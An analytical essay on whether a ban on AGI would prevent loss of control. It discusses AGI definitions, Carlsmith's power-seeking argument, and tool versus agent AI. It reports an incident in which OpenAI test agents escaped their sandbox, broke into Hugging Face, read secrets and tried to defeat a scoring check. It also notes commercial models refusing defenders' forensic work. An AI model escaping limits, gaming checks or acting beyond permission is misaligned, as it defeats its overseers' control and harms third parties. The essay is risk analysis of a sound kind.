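The disagreement became more pressing on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Asked whether this model could mark the arrival of AGI, Greg Brockman replied, "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was more guarded in another remark, "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he had once expected. He also left it to readers "to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualifies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

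Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. When a reporter asked about a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said that it no longer triggered anything in a contract. The term had legal consequences under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, which, according to leaked documents, defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Aguirre writes that this sum was revenue, while Hendrycks and colleagues write that it was profit.

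It is unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Forlini says OpenAI once required an AGI to do all such work at least as well as humans, and Constantin says OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. An AI that outperformed people at 60 per cent of economically valuable work would meet the charter's threshold but fall far short of the one Forlini describes.

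There is decent evidence that Astra has a good deal of all three of Aguirre's properties. It can operate ordinary software by itself, and Fried describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. It also helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. These examples make it hard to call Astra narrow or passive. But full AGI must match top experts at nearly everything without needing oversight, and even a long list of impressive tasks doesn't establish that.

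The journalist M.G. Siegler was unimpressed by the announcement. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he argues that nobody could ever agree on what AGI means, so it has become a marketing term and OpenAI loses nothing by using it to its own advantage. He is right that OpenAI had an obvious interest in calling its model AGI. Under a ban on AGI, the company might instead have a strong reason to say that the same model was not AGI.

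Others draw the line elsewhere. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that most experts still regard systems such as ChatGPT as narrow AI, which it defines as AI that performs "a single narrow function". But it also observes that ChatGPT does well at writing, mathematics and general knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. Aguirre anticipated this mistake, explaining that some people call language models narrow because they are trained to predict text, but that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is surprisingly general. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. Serious people have therefore described much the same technology as narrow AI, as an early stage of AGI and as AGI itself.

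### Is AGI a meaningful category?

Better evidence about what AI can do might not end this dispute. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the main definitions of AGI measure different quantities. Google DeepMind's levels compare a system's performance with that of skilled adults, while the 100-point test checks for a human range of mental abilities. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns to do something new. A phrase like "better than the average human" also doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much time and help each side gets.

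Aguilera Briones checked whether five kinds of definition support the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based purely on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. People who hold a sixth position refuse to give any yes-or-no verdict on AGI.

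One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the fact that they differ. Some verdicts would probably change now. The best entry in a 2025 ARC-AGI competition solved 24 per cent of the private problems. Forlini reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, compared with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's previous best model. That result leaves much less reason to doubt that AI can handle unfamiliar problems, though it would not persuade somebody who thinks AGI needs a lasting memory.

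Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. People can agree on every fact about an object and still disagree about whether it is art, partly because the word "art" expresses approval as well as describing something, and "intelligence" may be similar.

One reply is that a category can be useful without a sharp boundary. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but a six-year-old is clearly a child and a forty-year-old is clearly an adult, and the law can still set an age of adulthood. Similarly, a chess engine is clearly not an AGI, but a system that could run a company, do original research and learn any new desk job without help clearly would be. Aguirre defends his grades in much the same way, granting that they simplify but arguing that they are useful because they mark points at which AI's effects on society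 change.

I think this reply answers the complaint that AGI has a blurry boundary, but the definitions also put the boundary in different places. If a doctor counts people as adults from puberty and a court counts them from 18, they can disagree about a fifteen-year-old who isn't a borderline case under either definition.

 The remedy is to choose one definition and keep to it, which a legislature can do even if philosophers never agree.

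A blurry line is still a practical problem because developers approach it in small steps. If AGI arrives in bits and pieces, as Brockman suggests, there may be no release at which a developer clearly should have stopped. A government could still set the limit some distance below AGI to be safe, but by late 2026 people already disagreed about whether the most capable models were AGI, so a generous margin would rule out systems that people were using every day.

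### What "if AGI is never built" would mean

What the "don't build AGI" argument has to prove depends on how AGI is defined. Suppose a country bans any system that scores 100 on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues. A developer could obey the ban by building a system that has every ability except long-term memory and is far better than any human at programming or biology. The paper that sets out the test also lists several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including AI that can create pandemic pathogens, AI that can keep itself running indefinitely and defend its existence, and AI that can do all the research needed to build better AI. A definition this strict makes it easy to say that AGI does not exist yet, but very hard to defend premise 1, that AI causes existential catastrophe only through AGI.

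Setting the bar low enough to include every capable language model has the opposite problem. Premise 1 becomes much more plausible, because little besides narrow systems falls outside the category. But then somebody has already built AGI, so the condition "if AGI is never built" is false. The argument would have to be for withdrawing existing models or stopping further development.

Aguirre's full AGI sets a higher bar than a score of 100, since it requires top expert performance, so a ban on it alone would leave more powerful systems legal than a ban at 100 would. His definition fits his worry about loss of control fairly well, because people might be unable to stop a system that acts independently, can take on any task and outperforms experts. It fits misuse less well, because a system that only answers questions could still help a murderer. Whichever definition an advocate prefers, it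 has to stay the same throughout, because it would be cheating to use a high bar when arguing that there is still time to stop and a low one when arguing that everything short of AGI is safe.

Another option is to base policy on specific abilities instead of on whether a system is an AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the term AGI "not very useful" and says there is no clear point at which AGI arrives. It proposes focusing on three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. It also objects that a dangerous AI might not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. That objection does not apply to the later 100-point test, which Hendrycks helped to write and which ignores physical skills, but the paper's case for focusing on abilities still holds. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its "critical"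 threshold for cybersecurity, meaning the model could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The company limited access to those abilities without needing to decide whether Astra was an AGI.

It would be easier to test whether a model breaks a ban on specific abilities, but that would no longer be a ban on AGI. It would cover a model that could only do virology, and it might permit a very general assistant that was bad at all of those abilities. Anyone who supports such a ban accepts that generality is not the only concern.

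## Whether an AI must be general to escape human control

A ban on AGI would prevent every loss of control only if nothing short of an AGI could escape human control. The Transformer article assumes that nothing less could, without arguing for it. By contrast, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, names three properties that could together lead an AI to take power from people, and being an AGI isn't one of them. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

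### Carlsmith's three conditions

The systems that worry Carlsmith have all three of these properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world to predict what its actions will lead to.
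- Strategic awareness: the model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

An AI can have advanced capability without being general, because skill at hacking alone could be enough. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar for advanced capability low, and accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening. If he had to choose a more precise threshold, he would pick machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. But he thinks the danger could arise before AI reaches that threshold.

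Agentic planning does not need generality either. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays chess and similar games, as an agentic planner because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. He excludes thermostats, which react to the temperature without planning. A chatbot that writes a business plan on request qualifies only if it chose the plan to promote some objective. A planner's objectives can be short-term, and a system that plans only when somebody gives it a task can still qualify.

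Strategic awareness comes closest to requiring generality. Carlsmith's rough test is whether the system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, fails this test because its model of the world covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, includes the related condition that some systems will be aware that they are AI and know whether they are still in training.

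All this takes broad knowledge but not broad skill. Most people know what a surgeon does but could not perform an operation. Similarly, an AI might understand that engineers can shut it down and still be bad at medicine, law and most other human work. Such an AI would not be an AGI under any of the usual definitions.

It is less clear that anyone would build such a lopsided system. Training on text, the usual way to give an AI a broad picture of the world, also tends to make it fairly good at many things. A "specialised" agent adapted from a language model may therefore have a general-purpose model underneath.

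### Why a capable planner might seek power

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean things that help many different agents achieve many different objectives, such as money, computing power or influence. An AI trying to cure a disease will make more progress with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. So a strategically aware planner with objectives that its designers did not intend will usually have a reason to seek power as a means to them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of these means includes staying in existence, keeping one's current objectives, becoming more capable, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

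An AI can seek resources without being general. OpenAI trained two teams of narrow AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them. It didn't reward either team for touching the blocks and ramps in the game, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders also learned to lock ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. However, the only resources available to the players were inside the game, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning they did.

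Many faults in an AI do not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. People might die, but once the engineers noticed the fault they could correct it, because the system would do nothing to stop them. If it also tried to keep control of the grid, they would have to overcome its resistance as well as correct the fault.

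One objection is that plenty of intelligent people show little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them, and that laws and moral scruples hold them back. He expects that almost anyone would seek some kinds of power if they could get and keep it with little downside.

A better objection is that developers could train a system not to consider such plans. Carlsmith agrees that this might work, but thinks it would be delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option that it knew enough to recognise and that would serve its objectives. He also says the step from planning to power-seeking is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise treat the step as conditional, and deny that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

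The risk of losing control also depends on how far ahead a system plans. An agent whose goals extend only ten minutes ahead has little use for power that takes a year to acquire. Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives would probably help, but people will want AI to run factories and companies, which takes long-term planning.

### Four specialised systems

Applying the three conditions to some specialised systems shows where generality makes a difference. The verdicts below are inferences from Carlsmith's definitions.

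| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | No, because chess brings little power | Yes | No |
| Trading agent | Yes, if it reliably beats the best traders | Yes | Only if it models more than markets |
| Agent expert only in software and hacking | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Agent expert only in AI research | Yes | Yes | Probably |

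A chess engine cannot resist correction because it models only the game, such as how sacrificing a queen can lead to checkmate. Its model does not include the computer it runs on or the person about to unplug it, so it cannot plan around them. Faster hardware would make it better at chess but would not add them to its model.

The trading agent may or may not try to evade its owners' control, depending on the data it is given. If it learned only from prices and orders, it might make a fortune or help cause a crash, and its owners might be slow to notice, but it would not resist when they cut it off. If the developers also let it read the news, company emails and notices from regulators to help it predict prices, it could work out that it would make no more profit if its owners closed the account. It would then have a reason to hide its losses from them.

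This second version would have money to buy computing power or pay people to help, but it would not be especially good at breaking into computers or covering its tracks. Banks and exchanges keep records, and courts can freeze accounts. Unless the AI could also persuade people or hide its assets, its owners and the authorities could probably stop it fairly easily once they understood what it was doing.

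The hacking agent is more worrying because it specialises in defeating the kinds of software that people would use to control it, such as access permissions, monitoring programs and many off switches. An agent that can defeat these controls on other people's computers may also understand the ones on the computers it runs on. Carlsmith's first example of a dangerous specialised system is one that breaks into new computers and copies itself, and such a system could plausibly resist correction for some time.

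The hacking agent could also steal money and computing power, so it might not need to be good at business. Its main weakness is physical work, such as making chips or repairing a power station. It could not do this itself, and if it was poor at persuasion, it would have trouble getting people to do it. People could disconnect infected machines and rebuild them. A large model also needs powerful computers, which limits the places where copies could hide. How long it lasted would depend on the defences at the time, which might include other AI systems.

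An agent expert only in AI research has a less direct route to power, since knowing how to train a neural network does not give it control of a bank or an army. But its job might give it access to the code and computers used to build future models, and it could use them to improve itself or to give a successor its own objectives. Training a leading model takes data, repeated experiments and a great deal of computing power. The agent would have no independent supply of computing power, so people could notice the attempt and refuse to provide it. They might not want to, though, since they built the agent to produce better AI.

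If the research agent's successor were an AGI, the system that escaped would be general, so premise 1, that AI causes existential catastrophe only by way of AGI, could still be true. Premise 3 would be false, because something that people built instead of AGI would have led to AGI.

### Whether a few strong skills are enough

The best argument that an AI must be general to escape human control is that it would have many obstacles to overcome. Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". He lists things that might help a power-seeking system, including secrecy, hacking, computing power, money, human labour, social influence, automated factories and the ability to cause destruction. A system that excels at one of these may fail at another, and people only need to find one weakness they can exploit. An AI that can hide from investigators, earn money, win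 political allies and keep its hardware running looks a lot like an AGI.

An AI trying to escape human control would also face opponents much stronger than any individual. Even if it could beat the best human hacker, it might still lose to a government's whole security service, which would have AI of its own. Carlsmith thinks less capable systems have more reason to cooperate with people, because they are less likely to get away with anything else. He finds specialisation attractive for the same reason. An AI that excelled at one kind of research but was bad at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy would seem much less dangerous than a general one, and might be about as useful for curing cancer.

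Some evidence for this comes from early 2026. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that agents inside the leading companies could start a small deployment without permission. The agents would probably fail once people investigated, because they could not reliably hide large-scale tampering with records. METR found no sign that the agents were pursuing long-term power.

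An AI may not need every skill itself, because one kind of power can often be exchanged for another. An AI that steals money can hire people with the skills it lacks, and some will do illegal work if the pay is good enough. It might also blackmail people into helping. Human conspirators could even do the planning, though that would be misuse of the AI rather than an escape from human control. As companies automate more factories, vehicles and weapons, an AI will need less human help, so skills that would have been far too limited in 2021 might be enough later.

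How capable an AI must be to escape human control also depends on the people and institutions around it. For an AI acting alone, Sienicki and Sienicki consider its capability, autonomy, access to other systems and ability to persist, along with the weakness of the safeguards. They argue that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. For instance, a mediocre agent with the master password to a hospital's computer systems could be harder to stop than a brilliant one on an isolated computer.

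A few strong skills may well be enough for an AI to evade people for days or months, particularly if one of them is hacking. Keeping power permanently is much harder, because people would keep trying to regain control and would learn from their failures. A specialized AI could do it only if the world were very vulnerable or other systems made up for its weaknesses. So the claim that only an AGI can escape human control is probably false. Premise 1 is more plausible, because it concerns only existential catastrophes.

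### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and says that no human directed it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. They then shared discoveries, divided up the work and searched other companies' systems for help with the test. An unreleased research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

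OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the groups counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them joined the attack. By then the agents could produce the answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring system worked, so that they could keep it from rejecting these answers. OpenAI found that the version of the scoring system it was using did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack did not improve their scores.

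Hard problems seem to have made the behaviour worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and the ones that spent longest reasoning about a problem drove most of the activity.

The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

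The damage was serious but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild around a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*.

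Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help its community build defences (reported in The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). OpenAI has not published a total for its own losses. It paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, which it described as a significant setback for its research.

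### Whether OpenAI lost control

OpenAI lost control in one sense, because for about a week it didn't know that its agents had broken into another company. But once staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the tests and quarantined the research model. Because they had a clear way to regain control, the incident does not meet the stricter definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By that definition, Aguirre's claim that AI companies had already lost control of their products was too strong.

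The incident does support Carlsmith's argument about power. Bailey (2026) points out in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the agents did all this for "a single, narrow goal", which was to pass a test. That goal gave them a reason to acquire passwords, control of servers and internet access. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, although nothing suggests that the agents wanted power over humanity.

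Other agents refused to take part, including one that noted its peers were breaking into Hugging Face and judged this "clearly unethical". A different agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on the company's systems, but went ahead after another agent sent it "GO". Capable planners built by the same company could therefore respond quite differently to the same opportunity. Training probably also had some effect, since OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating in similar ways.

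Weak safeguards also contributed. A team at OpenAI had seen some of the forbidden activity in late May, and Axios reports that staff who investigated an alert on 27 June decided not to stop the test. The tests lacked some of the protections that OpenAI gives its public products. When the company later added the instructions and software it uses with ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it has fixed the problem, but its figures suggest that agents with the same abilities would have been much easier to control under better supervision.

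Hugging Face's response to the intrusion shows that AI can also help defenders. Its staff used AI to detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused to process the evidence because it looked like an attack, so the staff switched to a model they could run themselves. A power-seeking AI might benefit if such safety rules held back the people trying to stop it.

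OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", a term Carlsmith used in 2021 for early, containable attempts by AI to gain power. He thought such warnings would be valuable but might not be enough, because developers could correct the behaviour they saw without changing the underlying objectives, and more capable systems would be better at judging what they could get away with. A period without incidents might then mean either that developers had solved the problem or that their systems had become better at hiding it. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

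### What the incident implies for narrow AI

The incident is evidence about general-purpose AI, and it gives much less reason to fear narrow systems. GPT-5.6 Sol is general-purpose, and OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale. Hacking was the most important skill in the attack, but the agents relied on other skills too. Some read the research paper describing the test and tried to infer how the scoring worked. They also negotiated with one another and argued about ethics. A program that only searches code for errors could not have done these things, and nothing would have led it to attack Hugging Face.

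Whether the incident shows that an AI can escape human control without being an AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Neither model is known to have met Aguirre's standard for full AGI. If they fell short of it, a ban on full AGI would not have prevented the attack. Someone who agrees with Agüera y Arcas that the first large language models were already AGI could reply that AGI caused the attack. That reply is consistent with the claim that only an AGI can escape control, but it means that a product OpenAI now sells counts as AGI.

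A hacking specialist made by giving a general-purpose model extra training in hacking might keep most of the model's knowledge of people, companies and its own situation. It would be narrow in its purpose and perhaps in the jobs it did well, but it could still meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions. To make it as safe as a chess engine, the developer would have to limit what it knows and can plan for, as well as what customers use it for.

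## Whether AI tools would stay tools

People who oppose building AGI usually want to keep AI tools, including fairly general ones. Premise 3 holds only if none of these tools becomes an AGI after people start using it. But a customer might turn a tool that is already general and capable into an AGI just by giving it the means to act.

### The map program

The best-known case for tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on making superhuman AI friendly. One reason was that the institute seemed to assume such an AI would be an agent.

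Karnofsky's alternative was something like Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program doesn't score routes on whether the driver will accept them, so nothing in its design favors misleading anyone.

On this account, a tool and an agent differ by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, they can write "summarise" in place of "execute". IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have shown a person its top answers with a score for each.

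Karnofsky's proposal still included AGI. He expected a "tool-AGI", which he thought might help people work out how to build a safe agent. Such a tool would count as AGI under Google DeepMind's levels but not under Aguirre's definition.

Karnofsky addressed some of the ways a tool might become an agent. He said programmers could let it improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. If it needed more data, it could list what people should collect. Some people had also argued to him that somebody would deliberately build an agent to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that security measures should stop people from launching unsafe agents, so even the original proposal relied partly on enforcement to keep AI tools as tools.

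Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that a tool able to out-plan humanity would be much less like a map than it sounds. A program can't check every possible plan for curing cancer, so it has to take shortcuts, and its answer will depend on those shortcuts as well as on the goal people gave it. Researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. A planner that improved on their work would have to do original computer science and write its own programs.

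People might also be unable to check the answers. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a move would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, scientists might have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds.

Programmers could tell the AI to prefer plans whose consequences people understand, but Yudkowsky borrows an example of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction came true. The AI only gave information, but its answer scored well because of its effect on the patient.

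He thought tool AI would need the same specialists as a safe agent, but he did not claim that it was a bad idea or that any particular failure was certain. He also disputed Karnofsky's view that software naturally takes the form of a tool, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval.

Judging by modern language models, both men were partly right. Nobody writes the calculation inside these models, though Karnofsky imagined that people would, and people often can't check how a model reached an answer. But he was right that the thinking and the acting can be separate. A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it sends the emails or runs the code. Unfortunately, when one programmer leaves out this "execute" step, another can easily add it.

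### Why people replace tools with agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents would displace tools even if tools were safer. The first reason is economic, since waiting for a person to approve every action is slow, and the delay matters more as the AI gets faster.

Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to write a program and a person takes 20 minutes to check it. Skipping the check would cut the total from 80 minutes to 60, which may not be worth the risk. If a better AI writes the program in 6 minutes, the job takes 26 minutes with the check and 6 without it. The check now takes more than three-quarters of the time, and a company that skips it works over four times as fast. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

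A person working with an AI tool may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People who only supervise also lose their skills, which makes them worse supervisors.

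Most customers want advice only as a means to a result. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would often rather not drive. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but expects the pressure for it to continue. The engineer Eric Drexler, by contrast, has argued that narrow tools will win economically.

AI products since 2023 have mostly developed as Gwern's economic argument predicts. Early chatbots left users to take most of the actions themselves. In February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues) described the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that would do almost any task a person can. By late 2026, agents such as Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra were doing some of those tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the campaigning website If Anyone Builds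 It, attributes the change to business sense and user demand. The website has an interest in portraying AI as hard to control, but its explanation is consistent with the products companies have been selling.

The delay before agents became common also makes sense, because models still made frequent mistakes on long jobs and it was worth waiting for a person to catch them. The commercial case for removing that person becomes strong only when errors are rare.

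The Hugging Face incident suggests how hard it would be for people to review everything that agents do. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read the agents' roughly 70,000 messages. However, a bank may watch its agents far more closely than OpenAI watched that test. People can also approve a few important steps, such as payments, without reading everything in between.

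An AI tool can act without human approval and still have a narrow range of actions. A high-frequency trading program acts in microseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each order, but it may only be able to place and cancel orders.

### Whether agents learn better

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an AI has to find that temperature to within one degree. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it may need a thousand results or more. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500 degrees, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish after about ten tests. For simple problems like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

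AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a more realistic case. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions no person had reached. Similarly, a robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements might never see a successful grip, but one that could try things would build on its best attempts.

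Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A company with a good tool and a mediocre agent would still do better to sell the tool.

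The record since 2023 supports this part of the argument less clearly. GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting a fixed collection of text and could not choose experiments, yet it became more general than any agent before it. But developers now add a lot of training by trial and reward, and *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this makes systems more like agents as they get more effective. Even passive prediction teaches a model a lot about agency, because people with goals wrote the text. Gwern had thought this worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could play the part of an agent.

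Many of his examples also involve harmless choices, such as a network choosing which part of a photograph to examine closely, or a program choosing how many layers the next network should have. These choices are useful, but neither gives an AI a bank account or access to the internet. So developers could probably get much of the benefit for learning without letting a system act freely in the world. The economic pressure is harder to avoid, because customers are paying for the action itself.

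### Danger from answers alone

An AI that only answers questions could still give a dangerous answer, even if it had no aims of its own. The blog post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a model that only predicts text. It has no memory between questions, and it can do only as much thinking as a person could in about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a program a few lines long. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

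That program is an agent, since it takes a series of actions towards a goal. To produce it, the model only had to recognise that AI can write code, that running code gets things done, and that the owner had asked for something effective. It did not need a hidden desire to become an agent. In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. If the owner had run it, it might have crashed or placed a dozen orders, but the post also describes how it could grow into a mass of programs that improve one another until nobody can stop them.

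Forbidding one dangerous answer may only lead to another. When the owner tells the model not to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. When the owner asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. *Tools want to become agents* makes a more general argument. If people ask for the plan that makes the best use of all their resources, those resources include the AI, and a plan that uses it may well be better than one that doesn't.

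The first step of the paperclip story is realistic. Coding agents now work in much the same way, with software that runs what a language model writes. The runaway ending is speculation. One commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complains that the post presents an intuition as an argument, and calls the idea that agency is independent of the power to optimise "clearly false".

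The story also shows that tools are safer in one way, since a model with no aims would not try to talk its owner into running the program, as a scheming agent might. But the owner still has to read and understand the program. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary may leave out the very drawback a person would care about. People are also likely to check less carefully the more often a tool has been right.

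Good planning tools could also make later agents more dangerous. According to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, an agent built after years of progress on tools could use all of the tools' planning ability at once. The post considers slowing down the tools and speeding up work on agents, so that powerful agents arrive before the gap between the two gets too large. That would be a big gamble. But if the worry is right, breaking a rule against agents would become more dangerous as the permitted tools improved.

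### Scientist AI

The most developed reply to these worries is Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's group for a system that could be highly intelligent without being an agent. In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only calculate probabilities. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it chooses moves in order to win, whereas a program that estimates the chance of rain has none because it does equally well whether or not it rains.

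The design has one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses them to answer questions. It weights each theory by how well it fits the evidence and how simple it is, then averages the theories' predictions using those weights. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a new drug a 2 per cent chance of being deadly and the other gives it a 40 per cent chance. The system should report 21 per cent. An ordinary neural network might use only the first theory and classify the drug as safe.

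*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how developers would train the part that makes predictions, called the Predictor. The researchers think today's models pick up unwanted goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by earning rewards for answers that people like. Their training method is meant to remove both causes.

To prevent imitation, developers would first rewrite the training data to separate claims from facts. If a website states that a vaccine is dangerous, the data would record only that the website made the statement. The Predictor would have to estimate whether the vaccine is dangerous as part of explaining why somebody made the claim. It would likewise explain threats and lies rather than imitate them.

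The other requirement is "consequence invariance": training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. Developers of an AI that forecasts bank failures might keep whichever version turns out to be most accurate. A version whose gloomy forecasts caused customers to withdraw their money would look very accurate. Bengio and colleagues would train on a fixed set of data and forbid developers from choosing between versions based on what happened after release. The Predictor could still forecast that announcing a bank's weakness would cause a panic, but training would not reward it for causing one. The same rule would remove any reward for the deadly advice in Yudkowsky's example.

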